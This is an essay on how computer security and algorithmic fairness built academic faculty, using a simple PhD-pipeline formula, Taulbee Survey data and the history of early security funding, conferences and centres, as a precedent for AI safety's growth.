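# How computer security and algorithmic fairness gained university faculty, and what AI safety can expect from a similar path

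## What does a research field need before it has professors of its own?

Computer security, algorithmic fairness and AI safety are research fields that deal with the harm computer systems can do or suffer. Each began with scattered individuals and small meetings, and researchers in each have looked to universities for permanence, because universities train new researchers and keep professors working on a problem after a donor loses interest. Computer security took about three decades to go from a few isolated professors to a standard hiring area in computer science departments. Algorithmic fairness gained conferences, grants and professors within a few years of 2016. AI safety is at an earlier stage, and the other two fields are useful precedents for how far and how fast it might grow.

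Computer security is research on protecting computers, networks and data against adversaries. Unlike most computer scientists, security researchers study what happens when someone clever tries to make a program fail. The field overlaps with cryptography, the mathematics of codes and secret messages, but a system with an excellent cipher can still leak data through a badly designed login page.

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly, and of how to measure and correct failures. For example, a bank's software might wrongly turn down creditworthy loan applicants from one group twice as often as those from another. Fairness researchers study how to detect this, which definition of equal treatment should apply, and what trade-offs a fix would involve. Lawyers, sociologists and philosophers have as much to contribute to this work as programmers.

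AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that pursue unintended goals. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists among its topics the robustness of models against deliberate manipulation, the study of their internal workings, tests for dangerous capabilities, and proposals for governing AI. The paper also finds no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field, which makes it hard to count the field's professors.

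### How a department comes to hire

A faculty line is a permanent, budgeted professorial post that a university refills when its holder leaves. One appointment can last thirty years, so universities grant lines cautiously. In North America, a computer science department usually asks its dean for permission to search for a new professor, citing crowded courses, retirements and what rival departments are doing. The dean also receives similar requests from departments such as chemistry and history. Lines have also become a smaller share of university employment. Full-time tenured and tenure-track staff fell from 53% of US faculty in 1987 to 32% in 2023, according to an American Association of University Professors analysis cited by Higher Ed Dive.

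Once a department has permission to hire, its professors argue over which area should get the post. If none of them works on security, nobody can tell which security applicants are good, and nobody is hoping for a security colleague to write papers with. This disadvantage has little to do with the field's merits, and it probably makes the first professor in a field harder to get than the second. The department may still hire in a new field because students demand the course, a funder has announced money, or an outstanding applicant turns up in a search open to all areas.

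A new professor normally starts on the tenure track, the North American system in which a university reviews an assistant professor for a permanent post, usually after about six years. The tenure committee looks at papers, grants, teaching, doctoral students, and letters from senior professors elsewhere. Most of its members come from other specialties and cannot judge the papers themselves, so they rely heavily on where the papers appeared. A venue is a peer-reviewed conference or journal whose papers count towards hiring and tenure, and in computer science selective conferences have much of the importance that journals have in other sciences. A young researcher whose field has no recognised venue can submit to a general conference, where the reviewers may misunderstand the work, or to a workshop, which the committee may discount. Letters are also a problem for a small field, because one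 with four senior professors in the whole country cannot easily supply half a dozen independent referees.

A field also needs money for students. A doctoral student in computing usually receives a stipend and free tuition. Departments fund some students in return for teaching, fellowships fund others, and research grants fund much of the rest. A principal investigator (a researcher who leads a group, holds its grants and may supervise doctoral students) includes a research assistant's pay, tuition and a contribution to the university's overheads in the budget of a grant proposal. Grants commonly run for three to five years and a doctorate often takes longer, so supporting one student to graduation can take two successful proposals. People in universities use the term "soft money" for salaries and student funding that depend on time-limited grants rather than the university's own budget.

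A field that no funder supports can therefore have professors and hardly any students. The Association of American Universities' *How Federal Funding Uncertainty Is Constricting Doctoral Education* describes doctoral training as an apprenticeship with faculty, and links recent cuts in graduate admissions directly to unpredictable federal research money. The association represents research universities and has an interest in making this argument, but it is hard to dispute that a professor who doubts next year's grant admits fewer students this year.

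### Converts and new PhDs

A field can gain professors when an established professor moves some or all of a research group into it (conversion), or when a department hires someone who has recently finished a doctorate in it.

A field can gain faculty quickly when existing professors switch to it, because the department doesn't need to create a position or hold a vote. Those with tenure risk little by publishing in unfamiliar venues. Professors who switch bring their laboratories, reputations and students, and they can immediately sit on hiring committees and write tenure letters, which a new field has no senior people of its own to do. But professors who joined when a topic was exciting can leave again, and many switch only partly. A theorist who writes eight papers a year may devote two of them to fairness.

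Hiring new PhDs is slow, and it depends on the whole apparatus of lines, venues and grants. It depends, too, on the PhD pipeline, the sequence from doctoral admission to graduation to a first post, including the share who become professors. A simple formula puts both routes together:

next year's faculty = F + c + qsF − dF

F is the number of professors in the field now, and c is the number of conversions per year. The average professor graduates q PhDs a year, and a share s of those PhDs become professors in the same field, so the field's own students add qsF professors a year. A share d of the field's professors leave it each year.

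If c is zero, the field's size changes by (qs − d)F each year, so it grows only if qs exceeds d. This means that over a career, each professor must on average train more than one person who becomes a professor in the field. If the average is fewer than one, the field shrinks, however many doctorates it awards.

Rough values exist for all three rates, at least for computing as a whole. *Doctoral Programs*, a chapter of the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey, gives a median q of roughly 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor per year, or one graduate per professor about every 2.2 years.

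The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* records 267 faculty losses in 2025 at 109 departments and schools. Of these people, 105 retired, 101 took an academic job elsewhere and only 20 left for non-academic work. Professors who move to another university are not lost to the field, so excluding those 101 leaves 166 departures. Departments that reported consistently had about 37 tenure-track professors each, and 109 departments of that size would have around 4,000. That makes the departure rate, d, about 4%. The true figure could be lower, since some of the 166 will have been teaching staff outside the tenure track, and since a young field has few people near retirement. It could also be higher, because these figures don't count professors who keep their posts but lose interest in the topic.

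With q at 0.45 and d at 0.04, the field breaks even when s is about 9%, or one PhD in eleven.

That share, s, is the volatile part of the formula. Zweben (2009), in *Computing Degree and Enrollment Trends*, reports that 9.4% of new computing PhDs with known employment in 2007–08 went straight into tenure-track posts in North American departments that grant doctorates, down from 27.5% four years earlier. If q and d stay the same, a field barely grows at the lower share and doubles in about nine years at the higher one, even if the quality of its research is the same. For security alone, Zweben's table shows 8 such appointments among the 53 graduates who took jobs in North America, or 15%. At that share a field would double in about 25 years, but a figure based on eight people could easily halve or double the next year. First jobs also understate s, because many people become professors after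 a postdoc (a temporary research post after the doctorate).

Conversions matter most when a field is small. At the 15% share, a field that starts with ten professors has about 13 after ten years without conversions and about 36 with two conversions a year. Most of the difference is the converts themselves. Conversions can also sustain a field that doesn't train enough professors to replace those who leave. If qs is below d but c stays positive, the number of professors settles at c divided by (d − qs). With s at 5% and two conversions a year, that is about 114 professors. The field would look healthy from outside, but it would start to shrink as soon as conversions stopped.

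The formula is crude in three ways. First, it ignores the time between starting a PhD and becoming a professor. Zweben's charts of the pipeline allow five years between a student's entry and graduation, and a postdoc often follows. Of the 218 new assistant professors in 2025 whose previous position the Computing Research Association recorded, 38% came from a recent postdoc and 17% straight from a PhD. A burst of new doctoral students therefore adds professors six to eight years later. Second, the formula leaves out people who wrote a thesis on the field's subject under a supervisor from another area, who may be nearly all the junior candidates in a very new field. Third, it treats s as fixed for a field, but s depends on how many departments want a professor in that field in a given year.

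### What anyone can count

The main data source is the Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association's annual count of doctorates, faculty and salaries in North American computing departments. *Taulbee Survey 2025* calls the survey, which has run for more than five decades, the principal source on computing PhDs in the region. Participation is voluntary, and the set of respondents changes from year to year. In 2025, 141 of the 226 invited departments (62%) responded. The association warns that large, research-heavy departments may respond more reliably than others, so an apparent trend can partly reflect who answered. It now bases most of its trend lines on departments that have responded every year since 2020. Faculty numbers are also harder to compare with earlier years because the association first gave departments formal definitions of faculty roles in 2025.

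The Taulbee Survey is less useful for the history of a specialty than its age suggests. The tables in the Computing Research Association's *2006-2007 Taulbee Survey* (2008) sort new PhDs into ten categories, none of which is security. A security thesis from that year would be counted under operating systems and networks, theory, or "Other/Unknown", which holds 422 of the 1,775 graduates. The association added "Information Assurance/Security" when it revised the categories a year later (Zweben, *2007-2008 Taulbee Survey*, 2009), decades after the field began holding conferences. The figures form a usable series from then on. The association's *Taulbee In-Depth* (2012) reports 287 security PhDs for 2008–2011, or 5.2% of those with a listed specialty, and a later table in its *Expanding the Pipeline* reports 636 of 10,274, or 6.2%.

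These are counts of doctorates. The Computing Research Association's index to the 2025 tables lists tables of faculty by rank, gender, ethnicity and salary, but none by research area. So the survey has no direct figure for F, even in security.

Even the number of security doctorates depends on who is counting and what they count. A presentation by CAE Community (2025), a network of US colleges that teach cybersecurity, compares 118 security doctorates in the federal government's 2022 data, from just seven universities, with 79 in the Taulbee Survey. The federal figure covers degrees in programmes classified as security, while the Taulbee figure covers graduates whose departments name security as their specialty, whatever the title of the degree. A student who writes on malware for an ordinary computer science doctorate therefore belongs only in the Taulbee count. The federal Survey of Earned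 Doctorates, which questions graduates directly, has a much higher response rate, above 90% according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), but it too counts people at graduation, years before most of them could be professors.

Job advertisements are a more direct measure of what departments want. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2024) covers advertisements from 423 institutions with 865 tenure-track posts to fill. According to CAE Community, security accounted for 18% of the posts and had held about that share for five years. Wills cautions that a search does not always lead to a hire, and in 2025 departments failed to fill 22% of the assistant professorships they tried to fill. In Wills's full report, security is the most sought area at colleges that award only bachelor's or master's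 degrees, but it comes behind artificial intelligence and related areas at universities with doctoral programmes. A security professor at a bachelor's college adds to F but trains no PhDs, and so adds nothing to qsF.

Publication-based rankings can offer a direct way to count professors. The best known is CSRankings, a website started by Emery Berger of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. For each area, it credits professors with their papers at a few selective conferences and splits the credit for each paper among its authors. Anyone can use it to list the professors who published at the leading security conferences in a given period. The list will include a database researcher with one security paper and omit a security researcher who publishes elsewhere, but these errors are at least consistent over time.

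The method needs a settled list of conferences, which makes fairness and AI safety hard to count. Both fields publish many papers in general machine learning conferences, where a ranking by venue cannot separate their papers from the rest. The association's table for 2008–2011 lists nineteen specialties, and neither field is among them. A department might report a fairness thesis under artificial intelligence, theory, databases or social computing, and the survey would miss a thesis in law or sociology. An AI safety thesis would most likely be counted under artificial intelligence and machine learning, which Inside Higher Ed reports as the specialty of 28% of new computing PhDs in one survey year.

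The remaining method is to compile a list by hand, reading web pages and deciding who belongs. This can catch people whom every other method misses, but the result depends on the compiler's idea of the field, and ideas of AI safety differ enormously. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems is AI safety, which would include nearly all of algorithmic fairness. They observe that people in the field often use a narrower definition, centred on catastrophic risks from future systems, and treat research on bias or privacy as marginal. The broad definition is hard to use for counting because it depends on a project's aim, which no survey form or list of publications records. A professor who studies how attackers manipulate image classifiers could reasonably be counted in security, AI safety, or both, and also in fairness if the attacks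 work better on dark-skinned faces.

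## How did computer security get its first professors and conferences?

The US Department of Defense paid for most early research on computer security because it was one of the first large organisations to need it. Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, created the need. Until the late 1960s, an agency could protect classified data by locking the computer in a vault and admitting only staff with the right clearance. Time-sharing put people with different clearances on the same machine, some of them at distant terminals, and nobody knew whether the software could stop them from reading data they weren't cleared to see.

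In October 1967 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) set up a task force on computer security. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the military, chaired it. The task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), lists about two dozen members. Only two worked at universities: Edward Glaser of Case Western Reserve and Jerome Saltzer of MIT.

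The Pentagon kept the report classified until 1975, so few other professors could read it. For its first five years, the field's founding document circulated mainly among defence agencies and their contractors. Yet the Defense Science Board, the advisory body behind the task force, stated in the original printing that everything in the report could be found in a well-stocked technical library and was already known to computer experts. It was classified out of concern that readers would take it for official policy, since government staff had worked on it.

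### What the military wanted to know

The task force concluded that no existing system could safely hold classified information while people without clearance used it. The Air Force wanted such systems anyway. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) gives the example of the Military Airlift Command, which mostly flew ordinary cargo and passengers but sometimes flew secret missions, and wanted to handle both on the same mainframes. In 1972 the Air Force convened a second panel to plan the research. Lipner sat on it as an employee of MITRE, a non-profit contractor that advised the Air Force. Two of the ten members were academics: Glaser again, and his colleague Charles Rose.

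The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), is about multilevel security. A multilevel secure system holds data at several levels of classification and serves people with different clearances at the same time. It has to stop someone with a Secret clearance from reading a Top Secret file, even if that person writes programs to trick it. The panel proposed a "reference monitor" at the core of the operating system that would check every attempt to access data. The monitor would also have to resist tampering and be small enough to analyse completely.

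That last condition moved the field towards mathematics. The panel reported that every known team of hired attackers had broken into the system it was testing. But even a failed attack would have proved little, because the attackers might have missed something. Only a proof could show that no program would ever get past the monitor, so defence agencies paid for formal methods, which use mathematical logic to prove that software obeys its specification.

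The four parts of the panel's recommended budget total just under $30 million over six years. The panel estimated that the Air Force was losing about $100 million a year by running separate computers for separate levels of secrecy, clearing everyone to the highest level, and using similar workarounds. It wanted the research to produce specifications the Air Force could use for purchasing, and complained that ARPA's existing projects followed whatever interested the principal investigator. Professors tend to see choosing their own problems as the main attraction of the job, so the panel's terms were rather unattractive to them.

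Universities did some of the government-funded work. The Air Force paid MITRE and Case Western Reserve to develop mathematical models of multilevel security. MIT took part in a plan to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system it had helped create, until the funding collapsed in 1976. But contractors did most of the building. Lipner names four projects to build secure operating systems that ARPA was funding by the late 1970s, and only one was at a university, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, paid for another such project at SRI, a non-profit research institute in California.

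Much of the early literature therefore consists of reports to sponsors. UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, an online collection of the field's founding documents, includes the 1972 Air Force plan, a 1980 study of surveillance issued by its author's consulting firm, and a MITRE model of multilevel security published as an Air Force technical report. An engineer at MITRE could build a career on such reports, but an assistant professor needed papers that a tenure committee would recognise.

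### How the funding chose topics and employers

Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University professor who founded one of the first academic security centres, argued in *One View of A Critical National Need* (1997) that military money directed research towards military problems. He added that the journals and conferences that grew up to publish this research had little room for anything else. Security graduates received few job offers, and most came from the government, its military contractors, or companies that sold to the military. A student who wanted to protect a bank or a campus network would have had few supervisors, publication venues or employers to choose from.

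The central topic was confidentiality, or keeping information secret. Businesses and universities often care more that their data is correct and their systems are running. Spafford jokes that Cold War doctrine allowed someone to blow up the computer, shoot its users and burn down the building, as long as the data didn't leak. He also claims, on weaker evidence, that the military discouraged work on practical subjects such as viruses and network break-ins, for fear that researchers would stumble on ways into government systems. In a later oral history, *An Interview with Eugene H. Spafford* (Yost, 2013), he says he tried for three or four years to find money for tools to take programs apart, without success, and heard privately that the NSA had discouraged funders, but he calls this unproven.

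Spafford worked on practical security and was asking Congress for money, so he had reasons to describe the older research as narrow. But Bishop, a colleague with more sympathy for theory, describes what students learned in a similar way in *The State of INFOSEC Education in Academia*, a talk from about the same time. He reports that multilevel security still made up a major part of graduate coursework because researchers had done so much work on it. He defends the material as a source of fundamental principles, but also says that students rarely tested a real system for weaknesses.

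Spafford had been interested in security since he was an undergraduate and consulted on it as a graduate student. He told Yost that in the early and mid-1980s everyone advised him that only cryptography or formal methods could lead to an academic career. He thought he was good at neither. Purdue hired him in 1987 for distributed systems and software engineering, and his first doctoral students wrote about software testing.

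Purdue had employed security researchers before. Dorothy Denning, whose work on data security was among the best known in the field, had been on its faculty but had left. Spafford could recall nobody in the department working on security when he arrived, except Samuel Wagstaff, a number theorist who taught cryptography. When a pioneer left, a department could be left with almost no security expertise, because the post belonged to computer science in general and the department could refill it with a specialist in any area.

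### The fight over publishing cryptography

Academic cryptography developed separately, and its founders had to defend their right to publish. Until the mid-1970s, anyone who wanted to send a coded message first had to share a secret key with the recipient, by courier or in person. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two strangers could agree on a key over a tapped line. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical cipher in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of very large numbers.

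Cryptography was an easy subject for universities to take up. It required no security clearance or laboratory, and it posed hard problems in number theory and the theory of computation, fields in which departments already had tenured professors. Established researchers could move into cryptography without leaving their discipline, and their colleagues could judge the proofs. Security researchers who studied how real computers failed had neither of these advantages.

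It also broke the government's near monopoly. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He warned that presenting cryptographic research at an international meeting might violate export regulations, which treated cryptography as a munition. Meyer wrote as a member of the society and didn't mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own.

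The IEEE was about to hold such a meeting at Cornell University, and two of Hellman's graduate students were due to speak. Stanford's lawyer advised that Hellman present their papers instead, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. Nobody was prosecuted, but doctoral students had more to lose from a dispute with the government than tenured professors did, and a student with two papers and no job could reasonably have picked another topic.

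The NSA then tried a different law, which allows the government to impose secrecy on a patent applicant. In 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order not to disclose a cipher device he had invented. The government withdrew the order within months, after protests. The IEEE Security and Privacy Technical Committee's *History* reproduces a 2007 email in which Davida says the affair led the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, to set up a committee on cryptography. The committee, called the Public Cryptography Study Group, brought academics together with the NSA, whose director wanted a legal right to review papers before publication.

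In 1981 the group recommended voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes but not compel them. Davida, who cast the only vote against the plan and so was hardly neutral, recalls that it "of course failed". Some authors did send in their papers, but Congress never made review compulsory, and cryptographers went on publishing.

After the dispute, American academics could by custom publish cryptographic research without asking permission, though no court ruling or new statute established this. Export controls on cryptographic products stayed in place, and in 1997 Spafford still listed them among the reasons why graduates saw little future in academic security. Researchers who took defence contracts also still had to follow their sponsors' rules. *Reflections on the 30th Anniversary of the IEEE Symposium* (Neumann, Bishop and colleagues) describes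 an acclaimed 1988 talk on Blacker, a military system for encrypting network traffic. The speaker could not publish the paper until 1992. A four-year delay could use up most of an assistant professor's time before a tenure review.

Cryptographers meanwhile gained their own conference and society. Allen Gersho organised the first CRYPTO meeting at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 1981. David Chaum organised the next one and used it to launch the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which has run the conference since. Five or six years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, academic cryptographers could review one another's work without depending on a government sponsor.

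### Where security researchers published

The rest of computer security got a suitable venue later. Davida and Rein Turn founded the IEEE's technical committee on security and privacy, which the society approved in 1979. ISI, a computing institute at the University of Southern California, gives the same year. Davida and Stan Ames organised the first IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 1980. Neumann and colleagues list 46 participants, including Diffie, Hellman, Shamir and Denning. The gathering was improvised, and the cryptographers left during one of the sessions on computer systems to talk privately. They did so again in 1981. The cryptographers and the systems researchers first sat on a panel together in 1982.

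For its first few years the symposium was closer to a workshop than to a selective conference. From 1984 the IEEE produced its proceedings in time for the meeting, and the organisers began to make reviewing more formal. So a professor who took up computer security in 1975 would have gone through most of a tenure clock before the field's main conference existed, and would have waited close to a decade for it to resemble a standard academic conference.

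Formal methods dominated the programme for much of the 1980s. Exceptions included a 1986 paper that distinguished military security practices from those used elsewhere, and a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson that presented a model of security for businesses, which want to stop fraud and error more than to hide secrets. The 1987 paper became one of the most cited of the period. But reviewers could still dismiss practical work. In about 1992 Spafford submitted a paper on Tripwire, a program he had designed and an undergraduate, Gene Kim, had written. Tripwire detects intruders by checking whether important files have changed, and thousands of computers came to run it. According to Yost's interview, a reviewer responded, "They've built this and it works, why are they submitting it to this conference?"

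The rejected author's recollection, twenty years later, agrees with what the symposium's own veterans say about those years, though one rejection is weak evidence about a whole conference. Three newer meetings began by serving people whom the symposium had served poorly. One of these was a security workshop that USENIX, an association of people who used and maintained the Unix operating system, held in Portland, Oregon, in August 1988, with Bishop as chair. The audience included system administrators who had to deal with break-ins themselves, and the workshop grew into the USENIX Security Symposium.

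The other two started in 1993, as commercial use of the internet was beginning. That February, a privacy and security group within the internet's research community ran a workshop in San Diego that emphasized working network systems. The next year it became the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), under the Internet Society. In November 1993, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, held its first Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in Fairfax, Virginia. Ravi Sandhu of George Mason University, also in Fairfax, was one of the founders. CCS gave the ACM a general security conference thirteen years after the engineers' society had started one.

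These four are now the conferences that count most for a security researcher's career. In the 1980s and 1990s, the most useful meeting for finding funding and jobs may have been the National Computer Security Conference, though it counted for much less. It grew out of a seminar that the Pentagon began in July 1979 to bring computer manufacturers into its new plan for evaluating commercial products, and it had become a national conference by 1985. Spafford described it to Yost as a mixture of conference, trade show and circus. Spafford met sponsors, police investigators and future collaborators there, and an organiser let his students in free if they worked as ushers.

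### The Morris worm and *Computers at Risk*

On 2 November 1988 a program by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself across the internet. It slowed the machines it reached by running many copies of itself at once, and severely disrupted the network. Most of the affected machines were at universities and research laboratories, so professors who had never thought about security couldn't read their email.

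Spafford, then in his second year at Purdue, set up a mailing list for people fighting the worm, took its code apart, and wrote a technical report on how it worked. Purdue mailed out more than 1,900 copies in six months, a departmental record, and the leading computer science magazine published a summary. He was invited to lecture across Europe and to write a book on viruses for a trade association. He had studied this kind of problem for years as a sideline that colleagues regarded as technical support or a hobby, and now he could publish on it.

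The worm also affected what the IEEE symposium would accept. Its 1989 programme included an analysis of the worm by two MIT authors, along with other papers and a panel on viruses and intrusion detection (automatically spotting break-ins). Neumann and colleagues suggest that this may have started the decline of formal methods' dominance. DARPA reacted to the attack by creating CERT, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University. People could report internet emergencies to CERT, but its staff were not professors and it did not train doctoral students.

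In 1991 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Computers at Risk*. The committee's chairman was David Clark, who had written about security for businesses. *Computers at Risk* called for a stronger programme of university research, partly to increase the number of qualified people, and proposed a new private foundation to promote security standards. Later advocates could cite the Council's warning to the government that the shortage of academic researchers was a national problem.

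Neither the worm nor the committee brought universities much money. The proposed foundation was never set up, and Spafford wrote in 1997 that few of the recommendations had been carried out. He told Yost that the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic academic research, had no programme that really supported security during the 1990s. Teaching changed slowly. The worm had exploited a buffer overflow, a mistake in which a program accepts more data than it has set aside room for, so an attacker can overwrite neighbouring memory. Programmers were still making the same mistake nine years later, and Spafford blamed this partly on courses that confined security to one vague chapter of an operating systems textbook.

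### The first university centres

George Mason University founded the first American centre, the Center for Secure Information Systems, in 1990 under Sushil Jajodia, who had come from the Naval Research Laboratory. The centre specialised in database security and in controlling who can see which data, subjects that defence agencies had long funded. Its location in northern Virginia probably helped it get federal money. Spafford, who was running a centre in Indiana at the time, complained to Yost that federal agencies had little interest in funding a centre more than an hour's drive from their offices.

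The Computer Security Laboratory at the University of California, Davis, came next. Karl Levitt, its senior figure, had worked at SRI on the provably secure operating system that the NSA funded, so the laboratory also drew on expertise that defence money had built outside universities. In 1990 a Davis group presented a system that watched network traffic for signs of intrusion. Neumann and colleagues credit it with laying the foundation for later intrusion detection across whole networks.

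Purdue's COAST laboratory followed in 1992, and Spafford's oral history describes its precarious start. At the National Computer Security Conference he met Becky Bace of the NSA's research group, who funded a short proposal on intrusion detection. He used the results to win a larger DARPA award, which he used to set up the laboratory. DARPA then wanted him to promise to try to detect all intrusions on a protected system. He refused because no program could do this, since a computer's records show what happened but not whether the person meant harm. By his account, DARPA withdrew the money after one year, leaving him with a group of students he had no way to pay.

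Sun, Microsoft, Bellcore and Bell Northern Research rescued the laboratory by agreeing to support work on security. Spafford already knew several of them through a software engineering centre at Purdue. They had shown little interest in adopting his software engineering results, but they wanted to know about viruses and break-ins. Their support was still soft money, but their problems differed from the Pentagon's, and the funding let COAST concentrate on ordinary computers that held no classified data.

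COAST grew mainly by drawing in Purdue faculty from other fields. Spafford needed to search computer logs for a pattern of events with other events scattered in between. He couldn't find a suitable published algorithm, so he asked Mikhail Atallah, an algorithms specialist in his department. Atallah became interested in the problem, found others like it, and went on to supervise doctoral students in security and start a company. Carla Brodley, who worked on artificial intelligence in Purdue's engineering school, joined to study how changes in a user's behaviour might reveal misuse. Both could keep using the skills that had earned them their posts.

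As COAST's membership broadened, it suited its home department less. Spafford says colleagues pressed him to moderate work that strayed outside traditional computer science. The arrangement changed only after Georgia Tech approached him about running a centre there and Purdue's provost responded by offering him a university-wide one, which opened in 1998.

Even established centres struggled to pay for anything except research projects. Bishop, who had moved to Davis, describes combining money from nine government grants to hire one administrator. The laboratory was studying attacks on routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, but had no router of its own to experiment on.

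A fourth centre, at Davida's university in Milwaukee, opened in November 1996 with three faculty members. Davis had seven by then, and COAST had almost a dozen, about half of whom had research funding. Bishop names seven other universities with smaller groups. More than a quarter of a century after the Ware report, Spafford estimated that only a few score academics in the country did any research or specialised teaching in computer or network security, and the four centres together were producing about three security PhDs a year.

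## Why did so few security PhDs become professors in the 1990s?

In February 1997, Spafford told a House subcommittee that the four centres had awarded 16 PhDs for work on security over the previous five years, and that three of those graduates had gone into academic careers. Spafford estimated from the Taulbee Survey that universities in the United States and Canada had awarded about 5,500 doctorates in computer science and engineering over the same period.

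The 16 security doctorates come from four universities and the 5,500 computing doctorates from all universities, so the ratio of 0.3% isn't security's share of computing doctorates. Spafford acknowledged that other universities were producing security graduates too, but he thought this happened only when a student with the right interests met a professor who had recently found funding.

### Could the centres replace their own professors?

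The pipeline formula gives a better idea of the field's health. Davis, Purdue and Milwaukee had about 21 faculty between them, and Spafford credited George Mason with "several". If that means about four, the total number of faculty (F) was roughly 25. The centres produced 16 PhDs in five years, or 3.2 a year, which is about 0.13 per professor per year (q). Three of the 16 graduates became academics, or about 19% (s), so the centres' students added 0.6 academics a year.

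Spafford gave no figure for departures. If 3% of professors left the field each year, an average of 0.75 of the 25 professors would have left annually. The 3% is slightly below the 4% or so estimated earlier for computing today, because the field was young. At that rate, and without conversions, the centres would have shrunk by one professor every six or seven years.

Small changes could reverse the shortfall. If one more of the 16 graduates had chosen a university, the inflow would have been 0.8 a year and the field would have grown. Excluding the half of Purdue's group that had no research funding from F lowers departures to just under 0.6 a year. The shortfall could also be larger, because Spafford didn't say whether the three academics had tenure-track posts or kept working on security. He also said that companies were offering some senior faculty well over $200,000 a year, so the 3%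 departure rate looks optimistic.

Timing also mattered, because Purdue's laboratory had opened only in 1992 and its first doctoral students were just finishing. Spafford expected the four centres to produce as many as five PhDs a year within three years. If the same share of graduates had become academics, that would have meant 0.94 new academics a year, and a net gain of one professor every five years. The centres' own students were at best keeping faculty numbers roughly level, and faster growth needed professors who moved into security from other fields, such as Atallah and Brodley at Purdue.

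Few security PhDs became professors in the 1990s mainly because the centres graduated so few PhDs per professor. The share of those PhDs who became academics, 19%, was not unusually low. It falls near the middle of Zweben's range for all of computing in the following decade, although that range covers a narrower set of posts. But the median computing department in 2025 graduated 0.45 PhDs per professor per year, more than three times the centres' rate. At that rate, the same 25 professors would have added about two academics a year. Some of them worked on security only part of the time, and 0.45 may be too high a standard for the 1990s, but the gap is large.

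Spafford testified again on 10 October 2001. *Statement of Eugene H. Spafford* gives figures from colleagues at 23 universities, which together had produced 20 security PhDs in three years. Each university had three or four computer science faculty working on security, or about 80 in total, which gives a q of 0.08, even lower than before. If 3% of these professors left each year, 31% to 41% of the graduates would have had to become professors just to replace them, and Spafford said that only a fraction were interested in doing so. Part of the fall in q may be due to new professors who hadn't yet had time to see a student through a doctorate, and to the inclusion of West Point, which trains undergraduates.

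### Better offers elsewhere

In 1996 and 1997, companies offered new graduates of Spafford's laboratory salaries in the mid-$50,000s with a bachelor's degree, $70,000 with a master's and almost $100,000 with a PhD. Spafford calculated that an assistant professor earned about $67,900, based on the average nine-month salary of $55,653 in the Taulbee Survey plus 22% for summer work. Professors usually have to fund summer work from grants, and without that money an assistant professor earned about as much as companies offered a security student with a bachelor's degree.

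This comparison favours Spafford's case because it compares offers to graduates of one well-known laboratory with an average for all of computing. Other computer scientists could also earn more in industry than in universities. Spafford said at the 1997 hearing that companies were offering his security graduates $10,000 to $25,000 more than Purdue's average computing graduates (House Committee on Science, *Secure Communications*, 1997). So roughly a third to three-quarters of the $32,000 gap was specific to security. He added that recruiters lured some students away before they finished their degrees. This would have lowered q as well as s, because those students never earned PhDs.

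Students also doubted that universities would reward the work. Some of the faculty and recent graduates Spafford talked to believed that publishers and tenure committees were biased against anything but abstract theory. He told the subcommittee that other computer scientists considered applied security unimportant and didn't take many of the people in it seriously. Some graduates felt that an academic career in security was futile and that they would make more of a difference at a company.

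The evidence for bias is weaker than the evidence on pay. Spafford reported what people believed, without counting rejected papers or failed tenure cases. He also compared the problem to one that experimental computer scientists had in general, so this kind of bias can't explain why security would do worse than, say, operating systems. Two months later, Bishop was more hopeful, telling security educators that universities were changing how they evaluated faculty and were coming to accept experimental computing, even though it leads to fewer papers than theory. But a student choosing a career in 1995 had no guarantee of that change.

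### Short grants, missing data and crowded departments

The shortage of doctorates had more to do with how agencies and companies funded research than with pay and prestige, which mainly affect what people do after a doctorate. In 1997 Spafford complained that federal agencies would support narrow projects for two or three years, but almost none of their programmes let him budget for support staff or new equipment. He told the subcommittee that faculty sometimes spent up to half their time on clerical work and maintenance. Even after Bishop's laboratory hired an administrator, he still spent eight hours a week on administration.

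By 2001 Spafford put average funding at $105,000 a year per security professor, excluding two universities with large project grants. He thought this would cover modest equipment, travel and a few graduate students, but not a long project. Several colleagues had worked on a fundamental problem for years and were beginning to understand it when the agency closed the programme. Others had to compete with proposals on multimedia and web applications, because few programmes were specifically for security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, started one in 2001. It had $5 million, received 133 proposals and funded nine. The Senate then removed the programme's money for the following year, so some of the nine projects would stop before they were complete.

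Some of the available research funding did little to advance an academic career. Defence agencies trying to cut costs wanted quick fixes for existing software, which sometimes gave professors and students nothing new to publish. Companies restricted publication and often ended a project as soon as they had a prototype. They didn't always want to pay for an evaluation, which could hurt their marketing plans, even though a doctoral student might need one for a thesis.

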